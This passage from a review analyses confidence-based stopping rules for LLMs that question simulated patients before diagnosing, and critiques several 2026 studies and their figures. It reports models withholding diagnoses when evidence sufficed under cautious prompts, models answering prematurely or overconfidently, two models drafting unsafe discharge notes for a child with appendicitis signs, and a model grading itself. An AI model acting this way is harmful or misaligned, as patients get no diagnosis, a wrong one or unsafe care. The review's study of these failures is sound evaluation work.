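MedConf did best in all six settings, but the improvement is limited. Under the same bell-curve assumption as for the existing methods, a threshold that caught 80% of wrong diagnoses would also mean asking more questions of 37% of patients whose diagnosis was already right at MedConf's highest AUROC, and 58% at its lowest.

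AUROC may also be the wrong test for this kind of score. A good measure of sufficiency should give a low score to a correct guess of food poisoning from two symptoms, but a low score for a correct answer reduces AUROC. Ren and colleagues had no separate judgements of whether each history was sufficient, so their results show how well the checklist predicts right answers, but not how well it detects missing information.

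One of the AUROC figures also needs correcting or explaining. MedConf's AUROC for Llama 3.1 on DDXPlus is 0.722 in the main comparison but 0.772 in the *ablation study*, which removes parts of the method to see what they contribute. The correlation with accuracy is 0.968 in both places, which suggests a typing error.

Another published figure helps to show which is right. Ren and colleagues say that MedConf beat the 27 existing methods by 0.129 on average in this setting. If MedConf scored 0.772, those methods must have averaged 0.643. But the best token-level, consistency-level and verbalised methods scored 0.593, 0.652 and 0.670, so the average can't be higher than

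$$\frac{10 \times 0.593 + 13 \times 0.652 + 4 \times 0.670}{27} \approx 0.633.$$

An AUROC of 0.722 would give an average of 0.593, which is possible, so the lower figure is probably correct. (The range of gains in the text, 0.030 to 0.126, doesn't match the table either.)

This changes how much each part of MedConf seems to contribute:

| Version | AUROC | Drop from 0.772 | Drop from 0.722 |
|---|---|---|---|
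| Without the structured format | 0.688 | 0.084 | 0.034 |
| Without retrieved passages | 0.670 | 0.102 | 0.052 |
| Without the list of findings | 0.657 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Without importance ratings | 0.639 | 0.133 | 0.083 |

Simply asking Llama 3.1 for a confidence score gave an AUROC of 0.670 on these cases. Three of the four reduced versions did no better. One of these, a checklist that treats every symptom as equally important, did worse than no checklist.

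MedConf was also much steadier than stated confidence when patients repeated themselves in different words. Its standard deviation averaged 12% of its mean, compared with 48% for stated confidence. Average token probability was almost as steady, at 15%. The test covered only repeated facts, and an unrelated complaint, such as an old knee injury, could affect the checklist differently.

### Searching guidelines before deciding

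KnowGuard compares the patient's information with a *knowledge graph*, which stores facts as links between pairs of items, such as a drug and a disease it can cause. Dang and colleagues built the graph from more than 300 World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines. It contains about 22,000 medical items and more than 100,000 links.

After each reply from the patient, KnowGuard searches the graph for facts related to the reply and follows links from facts it has already found. It then ranks them by

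$$\text{priority} = (0.2\,s_{\text{text}} + 0.6\,s_{\text{relevance}} + 0.35\,s_{\text{links}}) \times g.$$

$s_{\text{text}}$ measures how similar the fact's wording is to the patient's reply, $s_{\text{relevance}}$ is a language model's rating of the fact's relevance, and $s_{\text{links}}$ is higher for items that have come up often in the search. The multiplier $g$ is 1.15 for facts about the patient's own group, such as adolescents, and 1 for all others. Older rankings lose weight as the conversation continues.

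GPT-4 then reads the patient's information and the highest-ranked facts, and decides whether to ask another question or answer. KnowGuard has no rule for when the evidence is sufficient, so this decision still depends on the model's judgement. The formula also favours items that have come up before, which keeps the search coherent but could fix it on an early wrong idea.

Dang and colleagues tested KnowGuard on 3,061 cases without showing the model any answer options. They report that it raised accuracy by 3.93 percentage points and reduced the number of turns by 7.27 on average. The results below are averages over their three sets of cases. All three methods used written reasons and repeated sampling.

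| How the model decides whether to ask | Accuracy | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no: is it confident? | 69.2% | 13.0 |
| Confidence scale from *MEDIQ* | 64.4% | 5.7 |
| KnowGuard | 73.1% | 5.7 |

Both of KnowGuard's headline gains come from the comparison with the yes-or-no method. Compared with MediQ's scale, KnowGuard saved no turns but was 8.7 points more accurate. The second comparison is more useful for judging KnowGuard, because a difference in the number of questions can't explain the gain.

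KnowGuard's higher accuracy doesn't show that it is better at recognising missing patient facts. In the ablation study, adding facts from the graph to the guideline text raised average accuracy from 64.5% to 68.6%, while the number of turns fell from 3.3 to 3.1. The model became more accurate without asking more questions, so this part of the gain probably comes from better medical knowledge. Ranking the facts then raised accuracy to 72.9% but more than doubled the number of turns, to 6.7. Taking the patient's group into account removed about one turn and left accuracy almost unchanged.

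The size of the advantage is uncertain too. Dang and colleagues compared different weights on the same three sets of cases they used for the final results. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.6 to 0.7 lowered accuracy by about three points on average, so choosing the best weights may account for part of the 3.93-point gain. Also, for cases that were originally multiple choice, another model scored each answer by matching it to the most similar option, so a vague or wrong diagnosis could get credit if the right option was the closest.

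### Asking until one diagnosis remains

Abbasian and colleagues take the decision to ask away from the language model. GPT-5.5 interprets the patient's message, and a program uses a knowledge graph to find up to eight diagnoses that fit the symptoms. The program gives them equal weight. With $K$ diagnoses left, its uncertainty is

$$H = \log_2 K \text{ bits}.$$

The program then looks for the question that would reduce this uncertainty most on average. With eight diagnoses, the uncertainty is 3 bits. Asking about a symptom linked to four of them leaves four whichever way the patient answers, so it removes 1 bit. Asking about a symptom linked to only one removes 0.54 bits on average, and asking about a symptom linked to all eight removes nothing.

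The program asks another question only if all of these conditions hold:

- more than one diagnosis remains;
- the patient's answer to at least one unasked question could narrow the list;
- it has asked fewer than five questions.

GPT-5.5 only puts the chosen question into words. If several diagnoses remain when the questioning stops, the program looks for a broader disease family that covers at least half of the original candidates. It abstains if it can't find one, or if it found no diagnosis to begin with.

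This rule separates the reasons for uncertainty better than a confidence score does. The program asks another question if a fact about the patient could distinguish between diagnoses, and stops if none could, even if the case is still uncertain. If the graph contains nothing that fits, the program treats this as a gap in its own knowledge and doesn't question the patient.

However, the rule depends on the graph being accurate, and it treats the links as certain. If a patient says they don't have a cough, the program removes every diagnosis linked to coughing, although people with flu don't always cough. If they say they do, it removes every diagnosis without that link, even if the link is missing by mistake. The graph has about 130,000 diagnoses but only 83,000 links from diagnoses to symptoms, so many diagnoses have no symptoms linked to them. The program may therefore reach a single diagnosis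 only because it has wrongly removed the others.

Abbasian and colleagues tested the framework on 1,034 synthetic cases with about half the symptoms hidden. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, diagnosed the cases either directly from the incomplete message or after the program had asked its questions. The table shows the range across the models.

| What counted as correct | Answering directly | After the questions |
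|---|---|---|
| Exact name of the diagnosis | 0.6–11.0% | 57.7–71.1% |
| Same group in a standard disease classification | 27.2–45.9% | 78.8–80.6% |
| Same broad category | 74.7–83.8% | 89.0–90.8% |

The gain on exact names is probably misleading. Always answering "viral sinusitis" would have scored 29%, far above any model that answered directly, which suggests that the models often gave another name for the right disease or named a closely related one. After the questions, each model received a record that included the remaining diagnoses under the names used in the graph. The broader measures depend less on wording and still show a clear gain. But giving each model the full list of symptoms without the graph would have been a better test of how much the patient's answers helped.

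In a second test, five models judged whether particular foods were safe for people with particular health conditions. All five were more accurate with the framework than when answering directly (86.4–91.8% against 81.3–89.5%). According to the paper's abstract, the models that answered directly weren't given the person's condition, but according to its methods section, they were. If the methods section is right, asking about the condition can't explain the improvement. The likely cause is the medical knowledge in the graph, which also gave the models a verdict on many of the foods.

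### Patients who always know the answer

None of these three methods has evidence from real patients. Ren and colleagues measured MedConf's AUROC on prepared records, and KnowGuard's simulated patient answers truthfully from a complete record. In the diagnosis test by Abbasian and colleagues, the simulated patient says "yes" if the full record lists the symptom and "no" if it doesn't.

Like the simulated patient in MediQ, these simulated patients are easier to interview than a real person, who may not know whether they have had a fever or may say "no" by mistake. MedConf could mark an unclear reply as missing, which would lower the score without ruling anything out. The graph program accepts only "yes" or "no", so a mistaken reply could permanently remove the right diagnosis. A version for real patients would need to accept "I don't know" without removing any diagnosis, but each such reply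 would use up one of its five questions.

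## How a confidence threshold stops too early or too late

Once a designer has chosen a confidence score, the threshold determines how many questions each patient gets. Changing the threshold can prevent some premature answers and some over-questioning, but other mistakes remain at any threshold.

### The same patient, scored three ways

Suppose a model has a 45% chance of diagnosing a patient correctly from the first message, and this chance rises with each reply. The confidence threshold is 0.80. The table shows the confidence that three versions of the model would report: one is calibrated, one is always 0.15 too high, and one is always 0.15 too low.

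| Questions asked | True chance of being right | Calibrated | 0.15 too high | 0.15 too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 (stops) | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.85 (stops) | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

The calibrated model stops after three questions, with an 85% chance of being right. The overconfident model stops after two, when its chance of being right is only 75%. The underconfident model's confidence is still 0.73 after four questions, and if further replies add as little as the fourth did, it will never stop.

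Changing the threshold fixes both errors. The overconfident model stops after the third question if the threshold is 0.95, and the underconfident model does the same at 0.65. This works for any distortion that keeps the scores in the right order. If a true chance of 80% always comes out as 0.97, the designer can set the threshold at 0.97 to stop at 80%.

To do this, the designer has to measure the bias on past consultations with known diagnoses, including some with incomplete histories.

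For a single threshold to work, the bias also has to be consistent across complaints. Suppose the model's reported confidence is 0.15 too high for stomach pain and 0.15 too low for rashes, and both kinds of patient otherwise follow the table. To stop after three questions, the model needs a threshold above 0.90 for stomach pain and no higher than 0.70 for rashes. No single threshold meets both conditions, although a separate threshold for each complaint would work. This could easily happen in practice, since Boie and colleagues found that average calibration error was more than three times as large in some specialties as in others.

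A large upward bias can also push reported confidence to its maximum. A model that overstated its confidence by 0.30 would report 1.00 after both the second and third questions, so no threshold could make it continue after the second and stop after the third. Bentegeac and colleagues measured letter probabilities that come close to this, with most clustered near 100%.

### Mistakes that no threshold repairs

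Now suppose the model reports a confidence of 0.70 at every turn, even if its diagnoses improve with each reply from the patient. If the threshold is 0.70 or lower, the model gives a diagnosis after the first message, when it has a 45% chance of being right. If the threshold is any higher, it never gives a diagnosis.

A confidence score can also fail by treating different patients alike. Suppose two patients have each answered two questions, and the model's confidence is 0.80 for both, but its true chance of being right is 95% for one and 65% for the other. The average is 80%, so the score is calibrated for the pair. If the threshold is 0.80 or lower, the model diagnoses both patients, including the one with a 35% risk of a wrong diagnosis. If the threshold is higher, the model asks both another question, including the one who has little to gain from it. Recalibrating the score doesn't help,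 because both patients would still have the same score.

Random variation causes a less obvious problem, because the trigger checks the score at every turn and stops the first time it is high enough. Suppose the true chance is stuck at 60%, but the score fluctuates and has a one-in-ten chance of reaching 0.80 at any given turn. If the fluctuations are independent, the chance that it gets there at least once in ten turns is

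$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

The longer the consultation lasts, the more likely the model is to stop by luck. This is especially likely with stated confidence, because it varied so much when patients only reworded their answers. A designer could require the score to reach the threshold on two consecutive turns, which would cut the 65% to about 8%, but every patient would then have to answer at least one more question.

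A trigger therefore can't do without discrimination, both between patients and between one patient's turns. Steady miscalibration only makes the threshold harder to choose.

### A limit on the number of questions

Even a perfectly calibrated model may never stop asking questions. In the table, the chance of a correct diagnosis levels off at about 0.88, so a model with a threshold of 0.90 would keep questioning that patient indefinitely. The same happens whenever only a blood test or a scan can settle the remaining doubt. A confidence threshold therefore needs to be paired with a limit on the number of questions, like the five that Abbasian and colleagues allow their program.

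The designer also has to decide what happens when the model reaches the limit. If the model has to answer at that point, it gives a diagnosis with confidence still below the threshold. It is usually safer to send the patient to a clinician, along with the history collected so far.

A limit can also hide a trigger that isn't working. With a threshold of 0.80 and a limit of eight questions, the underconfident model in the table would ask every such patient eight questions, and its confidence would not affect when it stopped. The average number of questions would look reasonable, so a test of a trigger should report how many consultations ended because confidence reached the threshold and how many ended at the limit.

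### What a wrong answer costs and what a question costs

The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer would be. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, give a model one point for a right answer, subtract $\lambda$ points for a wrong one, and give nothing if it abstains. With confidence $c$, the expected score for answering is $c - \lambda(1-c)$, which is zero or more when

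$$c \geq \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

A threshold of 0.80 corresponds to $\lambda = 4$, meaning that a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good. If $\lambda$ were 99, the threshold would be 0.99.

That rule suits a model that can only answer or say nothing. *When silence is safer*, a review of abstention in healthcare that also offers a decision-theoretic account of it, covers models that withhold a response because their confidence is low or because the information could do harm. In a consultation, withholding the answer leads to another question, which may improve the diagnosis but takes up the patient's time, so the calculation has to include that time too.

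Let $L$ be the cost of a wrong answer, $q$ the cost of a question, and $p_n$ the chance of being right after $n$ questions. One more question is worth its cost if

$$L\,(p_{n+1} - p_n) > q.$$

In the example, the four questions add 0.15, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.03 to the model's chance of being right. The next table shows where the model should stop, depending on how many questions it is worth asking to avoid one wrong answer.

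| A wrong answer is as bad as | Best number of questions | Chance of being right | Thresholds that stop there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 questions | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 or lower |
| 8 questions | 2 | 0.75 | Above 0.60, up to 0.75 |
| 20 questions | 3 | 0.85 | Above 0.75, up to 0.85 |
| 100 questions | 4 | 0.88 | Above 0.85, up to 0.88 |

A threshold of 0.80 is the right choice if a wrong answer is as bad as asking anywhere from 10 to 33 questions, so the designer needs only a rough estimate of that number. For a sore throat, a wrong answer may be about as bad as asking 20 questions. If the patient might be having a heart attack, a wrong answer is far worse than asking 100.

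The right threshold also depends on how much the next reply would add, not just on the harm of an error and the burden of another question. If more replies would leave confidence in the diagnosis at 60%, the AI shouldn't ask another question, however bad an error would be. A fixed threshold works in the example only because each reply adds less as confidence rises.

*R-GCRED*, a framework for depression screening, assigns a penalty of 2 to a missed case and 1 to a false alarm. If only those penalties count, flagging a patient has the lower expected penalty when $2p > 1 - p$, where $p$ is the chance of depression, so whenever $p$ is above one in three. But the system uses separate, preset limits to decide when to abstain. It withholds a recommendation if its repeated estimates vary too much or if it has too little supporting evidence, which happened in 8.7% of cases. The penalties therefore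 affect what it recommends but not when it abstains, which is the decision that matters most in a consultation.

Wang and colleagues tested whether models could decide for themselves when to answer if told how bad an error would be. They gave ten models from 2025 general, non-medical questions, with penalties for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. The models abstained about as often whatever the penalty, even when the prompt told them to base the decision on their confidence.

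The researchers then used the formula to make the decision, based on each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, this improved the average score of all ten models for penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.537 to −0.087. So it is better to apply the threshold outside the model than to leave the decision to the model.

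But all ten scores were still below zero, the score a model would get by never answering. The models' confidence was far too high on these questions, with calibration errors from 0.47 to 0.85. As a result, many wrong answers passed a threshold that would have been right if the confidence values had been true probabilities. A designer who calculates the threshold from penalties must first correct the confidence values if they are not calibrated.

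Another approach starts from an acceptable error rate. *Act or Defer*, from the Zitnik Lab, presents StratCP, a method that selects some patients for immediate action and defers the rest. It controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of those selections that are wrong, at a level the user chooses. Unlike the simple conformal guarantee, this controls errors among the patients the system acts on. In a consultation, deferral could mean asking another question, but a guarantee for one selection doesn't automatically cover a new selection after every reply.

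### Four scores in simulated consultations

Ren and colleagues tested four confidence scores as triggers in consultations with simulated patients. They measured accuracy and the average number of utterances, presumably counting each question and each reply separately.

| Score used as the trigger | Utterances per consultation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 5.20 | 24% |
| Share of the most frequent answer | 18.00 | 30% |
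| Stated confidence | 25.04 | 36% |
| MedConf | 17.84 | 36% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that average token probability is too high early on, which leads to premature diagnoses, while stated confidence becomes high only after the patient has given a lot of information. They consider MedConf, their checklist of expected findings, the best balance between the two because its scores are well calibrated.

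The differences in accuracy may be due to chance. Ren and colleagues don't give the number of consultations, but their figures fit 50 for each score. The accuracies would then be 12, 15, 18 and 18 correct diagnoses, and each average length would give an even total number of utterances, as it should if questions and replies come in pairs. With 50 consultations, each accuracy has a standard error of six or seven percentage points, and the best score led to only six more correct diagnoses than the worst. The difference in average length, from 5 to 18 utterances, is probably too large to be due to chance.

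The early stopping may come from the threshold and not from the quality of the scores. Ren and colleagues call the threshold "predetermined", but give no value and don't mention tuning it separately for each score. Without separate tuning, some scores will end the consultation earlier just because they tend to be higher. For the patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, average token probability was 76 and the other three scores were all below 70. At a shared threshold of 70, only average token probability would end the consultation at the first message. With its own threshold of 80, it would lead to a question too.

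A more cautious threshold can be mistaken for a better ability to tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a language model with intensive care specialists at predicting a later loss of blood supply to the brain in brain haemorrhage patients. The model rated fewer patients as low risk than the specialists did, both among those who went on to develop this complication and among those who never did. The study attributes the model's advantage to a more cautious threshold, not to better discrimination.

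Average token probability does have a defect that could cause early stopping, however. As with "anticholinergic toxicity", near-certain later tokens can hide doubt about the first. If only the first of $L$ tokens is uncertain, the lowest possible average is about

$$\frac{L-1}{L},$$

which is 0.50 for a name with two tokens and 0.80 for one with five. A threshold of 0.75 would then accept every diagnosis with a five-token name, but could still reject one with a two-token name. Tuning a single threshold wouldn't solve this.

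The fairest comparison in the experiment is between MedConf and the share of the most frequent answer, because their consultations were almost equally long. The final answer was right for 36% of patients with MedConf and 30% with the other score. This only weakly favours MedConf, since the difference is three patients if there were 50 consultations.

MedConf reached the same accuracy as stated confidence with 7.2 fewer utterances, or between three and four fewer questions per patient. MedConf may be a better guide to when to stop, or the threshold for stated confidence may have been too high, in which case a lower one might have reached 36% accuracy just as quickly. To find out, researchers would have to try a range of thresholds for each score, as Li and colleagues did for MediQ, and compare accuracy at the same average conversation length, with a fixed number of questions as a baseline.

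The claim that MedConf was well calibrated is also doubtful. If consultations ended only when confidence passed the threshold, and the score was calibrated at that point, then a threshold of 70%, for example, should have made at least 70% of the diagnoses correct. The best result was 36%, so all four scores were overconfident when the program stopped asking, unless the threshold was very low or an unreported turn limit ended many of the consultations.

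## Tests of when models stop asking

A confidence trigger replaces the model's own decision about whether to ask another question or answer. Most recent tests leave that decision to the model and record only what it does. They measure how often a model answers too soon, but not whether its confidence was low at the time, so they can't show whether a trigger would have stopped it. One 2026 study also measured confidence at every step.

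### When every option is wrong

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five models that were recent at the time. They took 500 questions from MedQA and 490 from AfriMed-QA, a collection from African medical schools, and removed the correct option from half of them. The models could choose an option or abstain. They also tested the models on open-ended health conversations from HealthBench and on requests that physicians wrote to provoke unsafe answers.

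The table shows how often each model answered when it should not have. In each cell, the first percentage is for a standard prompt and the second is for a prompt that urges caution.

| Test | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Grok 3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, right option removed | 64 → 42 | 81 → 65 | 75 → 29 | 55 → 48 | 78 → 53 |
| AfriMed-QA, right option removed | 68 → 47 | 82 → 66 | 73 → 34 | 53 → 45 | 74 → 48 |
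| HealthBench | 21 → 16 | 25 → 19 | 24 → 16 | 34 → 28 | 45 → 38 |
| Adversarial requests | 74 → 54 | 59 → 51 | 90 → 76 | 77 → 62 | 91 → 82 |

The exam results show how strongly a list of options draws an answer from a model. They say less about missing patient facts, because the case descriptions were complete and no reply from a patient could have restored the deleted option. (MedAbstain, which removed a key fact instead, is closer to a consultation in that respect.)

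The cautious exam prompt told the model to abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct. This is a confidence trigger stated in words, which the model has to apply to itself. The prompt cut the average rate of wrong choices from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most but also became less accurate on the questions that still had a right option. The other four models lost only one percentage point of accuracy on those questions.

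In both exam prompts, Handler and colleagues also asked for a confidence score from 0 to 1, but they report no results for it. If the wrong choices had low scores, a threshold applied outside the model could have caught many of them.

### Patients who leave things out

The HealthBench conversations are closer to what a patient might write. Handler and colleagues used 861 of them, and the five models answered inappropriately in 30% of them on average. That figure includes 250 conversations with enough context, where a direct answer was correct. Without those, the rate is about 42%.

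Physicians judged that another 181 conversations needed more context but showed no sign of danger. On average, the models answered 81% of these without asking for clarification, ranging from 73% for GPT-5.4 to 96% for DeepSeek R1. In 180 conversations that also lacked context but might have been urgent, the average error rate was 19%.

Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond to signs of urgency but fail to detect missing context when a case seems harmless. However, the study defined errors differently for the two groups of cases. The model had to ask for clarification in the seemingly harmless cases and direct the patient to appropriate care in the urgent ones. A model that sent everyone to the emergency department and never asked a question could fail every harmless case and pass every urgent one, so the low error rate in urgent cases is not evidence that the models detected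 missing context.

The cautious prompt reduced the overall HealthBench error rate from 30% to 23%. It told the model to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent, and to express uncertainty if it lacked information. It didn't tell the model to ask for that information. In one example, where a patient describes recurrent hand tremors, Grok 3 listed possible causes and gave interim advice with the standard prompt. With the cautious prompt, it mainly recommended an evaluation by a healthcare provider, which may well be safer but leaves the questions to the provider. Its score rose from 0.08 to 0.75.

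The adversarial requests produced the highest error rate, 78% on average, but many of those errors may have little to do with missing information. One request was to write notes sending a five-year-old home with antibiotics, although it described the child as having pain in the lower right abdomen, fever and three physical signs of appendicitis. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied under both prompts. Their answers were unsafe but not premature, because the request already contained every fact they needed to object.

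Language models also graded the conversations. The published rates come from grading by GPT-5.4, which gave itself the lowest error rate on HealthBench. Its judgments agreed fairly well with those of a second judge, Claude Opus 4.7 (a kappa of 0.685, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but that judge was also one of the models tested.

### Psychiatric notes, one section at a time

Testing whether a model stops asking at the right moment takes more than one message. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called Safe-Psych, which contains 1,048 notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania, translated into English. The model receives each note in three to five sections, in this order: symptoms on arrival, psychiatric history, a psychiatrist's examination, a psychologist's tests and other relevant diagnoses. In one note, the first section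 describes a woman with agitation, hallucinations and delusions of persecution. The second adds that she has a psychiatric history and that her symptoms began when she stopped treatment.

Two psychiatrists marked the earliest section by which each note supported a diagnosis, or judged that it never did. They agreed in 90.4% of cases on whether the whole note supported a diagnosis, and a third psychiatrist settled the rest. Because the psychiatrists had read the whole note first, they may have marked too early a section. That would make the test lenient towards models that diagnose quickly.

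After each section of a case, the model can give a diagnosis, which ends the case, or ask for more information. Any question gets it the next section, so Safe-Psych measures when the model stops asking, not the quality of its questions.

Presacan and colleagues tried two prompts on nine models. The neutral prompt asks for a diagnosis and mentions that more information may follow. The cautious prompt tells the model to diagnose only if the evidence is sufficient, to request specific information if it isn't, and to abstain at the end if it still can't decide.

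With the neutral prompt, most diagnoses came too early. When the psychiatrists considered the first section insufficient, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for more in over half of cases, GPT-5.4 in about a quarter, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in fewer than one in ten. The much older models in MediQ also rarely asked when asking was optional. But the neutral prompt tells the models to provide a diagnosis, so part of the failure comes from following that instruction.

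The cautious prompt greatly reduced early diagnoses and increased on-time ones, but it also left many patients undiagnosed even though their notes contained enough evidence. Several models made this error. With the cautious prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to diagnose about 70% of the patients whose notes contained enough evidence, yet it still diagnosed about a quarter of those whose notes never did.

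This is the strongest evidence that reducing premature answers can make a model wait too long to answer. A clinic that tracked only premature diagnoses would see them fall and conclude that the prompt had worked.

A separate test suggests why the errors vary. Presacan and colleagues gave the models each note in full, rather than in stages, and told them to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. The table shows how often four of the models withheld a diagnosis. The last column, calculated from the other two, estimates how well each model separated insufficient notes from sufficient ones, assuming bell curves of equal width for the two kinds of note.

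| Model | Withheld when insufficient | Withheld when sufficient | Estimated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.9% | 14.5% | 0.65 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 76.0% | 58.3% | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 31.1% | 20.7% | 0.59 |
| Med42 8B, a medical model | 8.4% | 4.8% | 0.58 |

GPT-5.4 gave a diagnosis for most of the insufficient notes, while Mistral withheld one for most of the sufficient notes. The two models were about equally good at telling the two kinds of note apart, and behaved as if they were applying different thresholds to the same weak score. A cautious prompt can make a model that behaves like GPT-5.4 behave more like Mistral, but this replaces one kind of error with the other. Only better discrimination between sufficient and insufficient notes would reduce both.

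These estimates are rough because few notes were insufficient. The published percentages for Gemini are consistent with a total of 95 insufficient notes, so each rate in the first column has a standard error of about three to five percentage points.

Presacan and colleagues also found that on-time diagnoses were more accurate than premature ones, and concluded that waiting makes a diagnosis more reliable. Waiting probably does help, but their comparison involves different patients. If the first section of a patient's note is enough for a diagnosis, no diagnosis of that patient can be premature, and such patients are probably easier to diagnose no matter when the model answers.

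### The same facts with the question held back

In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared early and late answers on the same patients. They split 1,035 cases, mostly from medical exams, into short pieces and gave them to 11 models one piece at a time. In one version, the model saw the question and options first, was told to wait until it had enough information, and could change its answer later. In the other, the question came only after the last piece.

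On the 600 cases from MedQA, 76.5% of GPT-5-mini's first answers and 94.8% of its final answers were right. When the question came last, its accuracy was 95.0%. The model could therefore diagnose most of these patients, but it often answered before it had enough facts. As more facts arrived, it changed a wrong answer to a right one in 20.0% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in only 1.7%. A system that ends the consultation at the first answer would miss those corrections.

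Fang and colleagues report that holding back the question improved accuracy by up to 62.6 percentage points over the first answer, with the largest gain coming from Med42-70B on a set of 99 skin cases. But this model answered 99.9% of all cases as soon as it received the question and options, before it had any facts about the patient. Its first answers were guesses, so 62.6 points is a poor guide to what a model that waits for more information before answering would gain.

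Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually waited much longer, and 87.7% of its first answers on MedQA were right, but it never settled on an answer in 21.7% of the cases. The published accuracies must leave these cases out, because a model that answers 78% of cases can't be right in more than 78% of all cases. If every unanswered case counts as a failure, Claude's final accuracy was about 73% when the question came first and 89% when it came last. So the instruction to wait also hurt Claude, the model that followed it best.

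Some kinds of evidence, such as laboratory results, also seem to prompt an answer. In cases with ten turns, Fang and colleagues moved the laboratory results to the second, fifth or last turn. GPT-5-mini gave its first answer on the turn with the results in 75.0% of cases when that was the second turn, 13.9% when it was the fifth and 8.3% when it was the last. Part of this drop is inevitable, because a model that answers before the results arrive can't give its first answer on the turn when they do. The sample also seems small, because the three percentages fit 27, 5 and 3 cases out of 36, although Fang and colleagues mention 249 cases with laboratory findings.

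Still, 27 of the 36 first answers came on the second of ten turns, which is a lot. A confidence trigger could stop the questions too early if a test result made the model much more confident without making the diagnosis much more certain.

### What an early answer costs

*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,050 published case reports into sequences of about 26 facts each, with ten possible diagnoses. After every fact, the model either waits for the next one or gives a final answer.

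Feng and colleagues defined sufficient evidence as the first point at which the facts rule out all nine wrong diagnoses. Three strong language models located this point separately, and the researchers kept only the cases where all three agreed. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds then checked 200 cases and accepted 94% of them by majority vote. On average, the point came at the 21st fact. This standard is strict because most real consultations end with some alternatives still possible.

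The table shows when five of the nine models in the main test answered, as percentages of all cases.

| Model | Too early | At the right fact | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 50 | 38 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37 | 46 | 9 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25 | 27 | 11 | 37 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17 | 44 | 8 | 31 |

The models that least often answered too early were also among the most likely never to answer. The same tradeoff appears in Safe-Psych, but here it is between models given the same prompt. Allowing answers up to two facts before or after the marked point improved the results but did not change the pattern.

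To estimate how many wrong diagnoses the models could have avoided by waiting for more facts, Feng and colleagues took each case that a model had answered too soon. In a fresh conversation, they gave the model all the facts up to the point of sufficiency and used its token probabilities to rank the ten diagnoses. The top-ranked diagnosis was correct in 49.2% to 78.4% of the cases where the early diagnosis had been wrong, depending on the model.

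A ranking doesn't show what a model would have answered, so the researchers also reran the cases with a program that blocked any answer until the evidence was sufficient. After that, the model could answer or keep waiting as usual. Kimi-K2.6's accuracy on the 178 cases it had answered early rose from 45.5% to 77.0%, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy on its 1,041 rose from 10.4% to 55.6%. Across the nine models, the net gain was between 29.6 and 48.4 percentage points. Only 1.9–6.2% of these cases went from a right answer to a wrong one or to none.

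Both runs use the same patients, so this comparison is much better evidence of the loss than the one in Safe-Psych. But no clinic could use the program, because it has to know in advance when the evidence will be sufficient. It also made the models read about four fifths of each case, so a simple rule to read everything might have done as well.

Patients also could not always supply the missing facts. In one case that Feng and colleagues print, a man has been losing his hearing for a year. The decisive fact is that a laboratory found fungus in tissue from his middle ear, which he could not have revealed by answering more questions.

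### Confidence and the decision to answer

Feng and colleagues also measured the model's confidence, which the behavioural tests leave out. After every fact, they calculated the probability the model assigned to each of the ten diagnoses, whether or not it chose to answer. This gives a token-level confidence score on incomplete histories, which a trigger for asking another question would use.

The confidence scores were badly calibrated. For seven models in their normal mode, expected calibration error over all steps ranged from 31 percentage points for Qwen3.8-27B to 78 for Qwen3-14B. An error of 78 points is almost certainly overconfidence, because underconfidence that large would mean the model was right nearly every time from partial evidence. The best models of 2025 were off by only about six points on complete exam questions, although that figure is for the confidence the models stated.

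Poor calibration doesn't rule out useful discrimination, however. Feng and colleagues trained simple statistical predictors to predict whether a waiting model would answer on the next turn and, when a model did answer, whether that answer was wrong. The table shows the AUROC for all nine models together as the predictors received more information.

| Information the predictor receives | Will the model answer next? | Is this answer wrong? |
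|---|---|---|
| How far the case has progressed | 0.833 | 0.807 |
| Progress and confidence | 0.835 | 0.845 |
| Progress, confidence, the model's inclination to answer, and recent changes in confidence | 0.854 | 0.879 |

Confidence, measured from token probabilities, helped to identify wrong answers but barely predicted when the models would stop asking and answer. Like the results from Wang and colleagues, this favours deciding with a rule outside the model rather than leaving the decision to the model.

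The last row shows that adding two signals to confidence improved the detection of wrong answers for seven of the nine models. The signals were recent changes in confidence and the inclination to answer, which is the probability that the model gives to "answer" instead of "wait".

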